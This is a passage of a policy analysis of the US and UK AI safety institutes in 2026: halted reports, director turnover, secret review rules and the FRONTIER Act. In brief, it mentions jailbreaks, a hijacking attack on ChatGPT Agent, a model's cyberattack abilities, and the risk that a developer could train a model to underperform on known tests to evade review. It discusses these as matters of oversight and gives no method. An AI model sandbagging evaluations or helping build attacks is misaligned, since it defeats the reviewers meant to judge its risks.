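On 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI says it completed the assessment on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). Later that month, NIST's website carried a second report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from Moonshot AI.

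So the halt was narrower in practice than the first accounts implied. Officials may have meant it to cover only American models, or they may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. It is less likely that they had lifted it, because ABC News still reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's known reports from the year before the halt were also about Chinese models, including its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Its last known reports devoted to American models date from 2024. The instruction may therefore have blocked reports that CAISI was preparing, but CAISI had no regular series on American models at the time.

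CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does include results for American models, for comparison. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI had arranged to test the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The government published these results five weeks after the halt, including a hacking score for an American model that the public couldn't use.

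This makes secrecy harder to justify on security grounds. Officials evidently didn't consider a capability score too dangerous to publish. A description of a working jailbreak is much more sensitive, but then the case for secrecy should be strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall or reliably repair. CAISI nevertheless publicly reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help with any of ten attack-building tasks. CAISI gave no instructions for misuse, and it could presumably write about an American model just as carefully.

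Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised a different gap in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan required it to study them. The GLM-5.2 report supports the complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but not propaganda. The omission is odd because the administration often criticises Chinese AI, and no public explanation is known.

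Khanna also asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports on models and removed documents about its testing agreements, and why two directors had left. The letter set a deadline of 1 September. Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had asked officials to clarify their policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

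### The framework nobody outside can read

The federal framework for reviewing models before release is more secret than CAISI's reports ever were. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House didn't even disclose when companies would start using it.

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the government under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, without a law or any outside oversight. This overstates what is known about ordinary public launches, but nobody can check by how much without the text of the rules. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the group wants the terms of participation, the names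 of the companies and the rules on who gets access. It asked the court to stop agencies from withholding records that aren't classified.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later sent a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has a good reason to hide the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid review, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. But a hacker gains nothing from knowing the procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can dispute a result. Agencies also decide internally which trusted partners get models early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening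 EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI* calls for published criteria for that choice, which officials could release without revealing any tests.

### Three heads in four months

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In a statement included in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, but gave no reason for dropping Burns.

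Burns was removed as director after four days, with no stated reason, so the next director has reason to think the job depends on the White House's view of particular developers. Burns would have been judging a recent employer, Anthropic, and its competitors, which was a reasonable argument against the appointment. But officials knew about the Anthropic job before they appointed Burns, and they could have kept Burns out of decisions about that company.

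Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out too, but the Commerce Department confirmed only a resignation. Arvind Raman, who had taken over NIST at the end of June, also became acting director. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported that the department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the post was still vacant.

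An acting director with a second job and no permanent appointment can run tests well, but finds it harder to insist on publishing a finding that senior officials dislike.

### Who CAISI's staff answer to

CAISI's staff formally answer to NIST and through it to Lutnick, but the White House seems to have helped run the center since the spring. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report from The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. If so, one of the people who stopped CAISI's reports in June was already helping to manage the center.

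The same report described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement at a different stage. All these accounts come from unnamed officials, and it isn't publicly known whether the three have moved.

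The informality is itself a problem, because if White House officials give an instruction while the Commerce Department remains formally responsible, each can refer a committee to the other. Budd sent his questions about the reports to Cairncross and Kratsios, while Khanna sent similar ones to Lutnick.

Still, there is a reasonable case for the move. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the officials who took Fable 5 offline in June. A CAISI official working nearby could have told them what the center's tests had found, and perhaps what another day of testing would settle. Supporters also hope that a more prominent center would get more money. Congress controls its funding, but a request from the president would probably help.

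Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) likewise argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. After the dispute with Anthropic, the danger seems at least as real that officials could publish a damaging result about a company they dislike and withhold an equally bad one about a friendlier competitor. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding for either reason.

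AISI has no stronger legal protection. It belongs to a ministry, so a minister could probably stop a report. It looks more independent because it has published an account of its own failure and disagreed in public with a developer it depends on, and because no British minister is known to have ordered it to stop publishing. A new government could restrict what it publishes without passing a law.

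### A sound finding and a convenient one

Selective publication can mislead people even when every report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and finds a serious weakness in 10. Officials release all 10 clean reports but only two of the bad ones. A reader sees 10 clean reports out of 12 and concludes that about 83% of the models are sound, when only half are. The reader can't correct the mistake without knowing how many tests there were, so publishing even a running total would help.

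Both of the July reports found that American models were ahead, which suited the administration. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 41 tasks from the Kimi K3 report in which a model had to build a complete attack. The leading American models completed 20 and Kimi K3 completed none. But the testers also found that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once someone gave it access to the network. Lutnick promoted the report online as evidence of American leadership.

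The GLM-5.2 report seems sound as well as convenient. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier, and UK AISI found a similar lag in its own tests. CAISI also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked, a result in the Chinese model's favour. It described its methods in some detail, and since the model's weights are public, other researchers can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks.

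CAISI used the same report to contradict the developer. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software engineering test. Although Z.ai's claim was about ability rather than safety, customers could see that a government tester disagreed with it, and by how much. They have no comparable CAISI report on the claims American developers made about their models in 2026.

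### Delayed and redacted reports

Much of this conflict looks avoidable. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw commonly tell the company privately, then publish once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes, often after 90 days. The institutes have done something similar. CAISI's hijacking attack on ChatGPT Agent became public after OpenAI had fixed the flaw, and AISI's 2026 figures on open models draw on internal tests from 2025.

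Developers replace their models so quickly that a report delayed by 90 days can be out of date by the time customers receive it. For Fable 5, which launched on 9 June, the delay would have ended on 7 September, six days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. An institute could instead publish a short notice at launch and the full report later. The notice would state which version the institute tested, how long it had, what access it got and whether any serious problem remained unresolved.

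The last item on that list might encourage attackers to look for more jailbreaks. But OpenAI has already said publicly that AISI expected to find more in GPT-5.6, so at least one developer thought the risk acceptable.

Delaying publication doesn't help with a weakness that nobody can fix, as in an open-weight model, or with a type of jailbreak that keeps appearing in new variants. In these cases, an institute could permanently withhold the method but publish how much expert effort the attack took and what kinds of request it worked on. A few findings might be too dangerous to describe even in that much detail, but the institute could still report how many it withheld.

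Publishing a redacted report would address the security concern almost completely. Whether it also addressed the worry about convenient findings would depend on who made the redactions and when they set the rules. If White House officials choose what to remove after seeing the result, outsiders are hardly better off. A developer that redacts a report about itself, as Anthropic did with METR's report, has the same conflict of interest. If the institute commits to a publication date and a list of permitted redactions before it receives the model, outsiders can treat a missing report as a warning.

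An established practice of publishing can end. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office issued public reports even though it routinely handles military secrets. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) traces the office's live-fire testing to 1986, when Congress acted after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The Pentagon ended the public reports in 2026, two months after congressional auditors warned that it would field new weapons faster than the office could find their problems.

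## Proposals to give the institutes more authority

A reform could give AISI or CAISI more money or a legal basis. It could also require developers to submit their models, set a standard the models must meet, or let someone block a release. In the US Congress, the bill that would directly help CAISI offers mostly money and a legal basis, while the bill that contains stronger powers would give them to bodies other than CAISI. In Britain, the governing party promised binding rules in 2024, but no government bill is publicly known.

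### Money and a place in law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

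The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes this to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

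A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But no provision described in published accounts of the bill would have stopped officials from halting CAISI's reports or removing its director in 2026. The bill calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more authority and whether it should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

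### Private verifiers under licence

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed a much bigger role for CAISI. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes as a 269-page discussion draft, meant to gather comments before they introduced a bill. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and moved the center out of NIST.

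CAISI would also have licensed "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that audit developers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would have required each large developer to hire one to check that it was following its own safety framework and that the framework was adequate. The verifiers would have reported to CAISI, but developers would not have had to follow their recommendations. CAISI would therefore have controlled who could review a model, but not what happened to the model.

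According to Transformer, the draft all but failed because it overrode more state AI laws than most Democrats could accept. On 23 July its sponsors introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI. The bill keeps the licensed verifiers, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them instead. It creates the Under Secretary's office in one line of its definitions, authorises no funding for it and gives it no special power to hire experts. The office would have 180 days to write most of the rules.

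The bill sets a legal standard, which neither institute has. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is expected to bring $60 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $20 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. But if the developer persuades its verifier that the benefits are $120 billion, the model passes with the same 5% chance of catastrophe. A standard like this allows more danger from a more valuable model, and estimates of a new product's value are easy to inflate.

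Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it doesn't fix technical standards in law, where they would soon be out of date. Each would-be verifier proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. But developers choose their verifiers, and presumably pay them, so they have a reason to look for lenient ones. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, replies that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

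The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turned out to fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A verifier that suspects a fault would therefore be much safer recording it. This might produce long lists of trivial warnings, but too many warnings are probably a smaller problem than too few.

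A company would need a verifier only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Ruling out lower thresholds looks like a mistake, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to train capable models, and a small company's model could become dangerous without the company meeting the thresholds.

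LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI. OpenAI has since endorsed the bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill isn't known to have passed either chamber.

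### An order to stop

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", including its use inside the company that made it. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding.

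If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for suspending Fable 5 and the conditions for lifting the suspension. Anthropic could have asked for a quick hearing, with the burden on Lutnick to justify the order, and then gone to court. Lutnick couldn't have used export controls for the same purpose, because the bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still have given another reason for using export controls, such as their suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos.

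Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could write the same exploit. The bill is unclear about whether that defence would help. It counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its exemption for public information covers only what people can find outside a foundation model, a broad category that includes chatbots.

This power is more like a car recall than drug approval, since a model can go on sale unless the Secretary acts. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. CAISI could also offer test results, but the bill doesn't require anyone to request them.

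Fewer proposals would require evaluations before deployment. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as an example, but that bill is mainly about discrimination rather than weapons or hacking.

### Separating the threshold from the test

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch a mistake. For example, if the NSA's tests missed some kind of attack, the agency would use those same tests to conclude that a model was below the threshold.

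Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme under which independent assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them.

These centres don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and staff who know the subject. Liu concedes that an extra assessor takes extra time. That could be a serious problem in a 30-day review, and FedRAMP is a discouraging precedent because its approvals have often taken many months. The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, since they would be designated by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The plan needs no new statute, but no agency is known to have adopted it.

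*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, goes further. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, much as the government does for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do at large banks, and would have full access to the companies' models. This would answer two of the hardest questions about the institutes: who sets the standard and whether developers must let testers in. The proposal doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release.

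### Britain's slower route

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the Financial Times reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned to legislate within a year to make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. No such law passed within the year, and in September 2026 Narayan was still keeping the options open.

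For now, the government has chosen to work on standards. On 22 September the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. In its October plan, UK AISI treats this as a technical task. It argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, particularly because dangers now appear while a model is still in development. AISI wants to develop better practices with developers, whose participation would still be voluntary, and says the results could later inform formal standards.

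Voluntary practices can become binding. If AISI and the main developers agree on how to monitor agents during a test, a standards body can write that down, and a government department or an insurer can then require it in a contract. Parliament could eventually put it into law. Developers may use their role in setting the practice to keep out anything expensive. But without a voluntary agreement, a future law would have no established practice to build on, and AISI learned in July how much a missing monitoring system can matter.

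*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. One difficulty is that developers may share less with an institute they expect to become their regulator.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest that AISI depend less on early access. They would have it help build a British industry of private AI testers. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and could help define the requirements for firms that test AI for uses such as the electricity grid. The national accreditation service would then certify the firms that qualify. AISI could also do more research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents, which doesn't require access to unreleased models.

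All of this work would continue even if the White House again asked developers to withhold their models. But it would need a wider mandate from ministers, and it could give AISI an awkward interest in the success of the industry whose standards it helps to write. It also can't replace early access, because even a well-run testing industry wouldn't have found the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch unless OpenAI had given someone access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose putting less emphasis on pre-launch tests rather than ending them, which seems sensible.

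### Should the tester also decide?

The best reason to keep testing separate from the power to block launches is probably that companies will be more candid with testers who lack that power. In 2025 Anthropic gave testers a list of known weaknesses, and OpenAI's staff met AISI's about once a week. If AISI could block a launch, each company's lawyers would want to review such information before it was shared. In aviation, pilots were similarly reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could take away their licences, so NASA has run America's confidential system for reporting safety problems since the 1970s.

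A law can compel disclosure instead. The FRONTIER Act would entitle verifiers to unredacted records at any time and fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation. Testers would then get existing documents, but not an engineer's hunch about where to look next. A stronger reply is that candour depends on the consequences a finding can have for the developer, whichever office makes the decision. NASA removes the names from its reports before sharing them. A jailbreak report that has to identify the model can't protect the developer in this way, and since June every developer has known that a product can be taken offline within a day or so of a warning to the right official. Separating the tester from the decision-maker may therefore protect candour less than it seems to, unless rules specify when a finding can lead to an order.

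Informal advice is also faster than formal review. OpenAI took one day to make repairs after CAISI's hijacking attack, while the FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug is ten months. Anthropic released several major models between June and November 2026. But a law can set a deadline for review. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can go ahead if it doesn't object or ask for more information. A similar rule for models would delay a release by a few weeks. However, an understaffed reviewer would let models through by default, so safety would depend partly on CAISI's budget.

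There may not be enough experts for either arrangement. An institute that can refuse a model has to write decisions that survive in court, and its best hackers would have less time for testing because they would have to work with lawyers. Using private verifiers spreads the work, but they would recruit from the same small group of people and could pay them more than an institute can. More verifiers also wouldn't make the tests themselves better. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it's notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. That difficulty is a good argument for starting with narrow powers, such as requiring a developer to give access and to answer findings in writing, because they don't depend on measuring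 exactly how safe a model is.

A shortage of experts can also lead to capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A licensing body that had to borrow its testers from Anthropic and OpenAI could be captured in the same way. An adviser can be captured too, and AISI already depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, though a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

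### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks makes a different charge of capture, that Anthropic wants regulation for its own benefit. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the argument intensified in August. Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that issue driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy. He claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open-source rivals.

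The economics behind the charge are sound. If complying with a rule costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue will hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million can't comply. Amodei replied that the effect depends on what the regulation requires, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies while helping smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most capable models.

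The FRONTIER Act's thresholds work similarly. They largely address the objection about start-ups, since no start-up with $10 million in revenue would need a verifier, but they do so by excluding some models. They do less to address the worry that big companies will shape the standard itself. OpenAI's support for the bill could mean that it accepts outside scrutiny, or that it expects scrutiny to be less of a burden for it than for a competitor. However, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and requires a yearly report to Congress on whether they still are.

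Kahn thinks licensing doesn't have to end in capture, and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation supports both Kahn and Sacks. The industry is huge and remarkably safe under strict licensing, but very few companies can build a large airliner.

By September the two sides were arguing about the pace of AI as well as licences. The journalist Lexie White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, that OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal, and that Sacks dismissed it. The White House and several leading companies then chose a voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes their joint document as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

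In 2026, officials took Fable 5 offline in June and had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, without a published standard or a deadline for deciding. Sacks's argument would support self-regulation better if the government had stayed out of releases that year. A start-up can read a licensing law and work out what it has to do, but it can't do that with an unpublished framework, and it is much less likely than OpenAI to be able to reach the Commerce Secretary.
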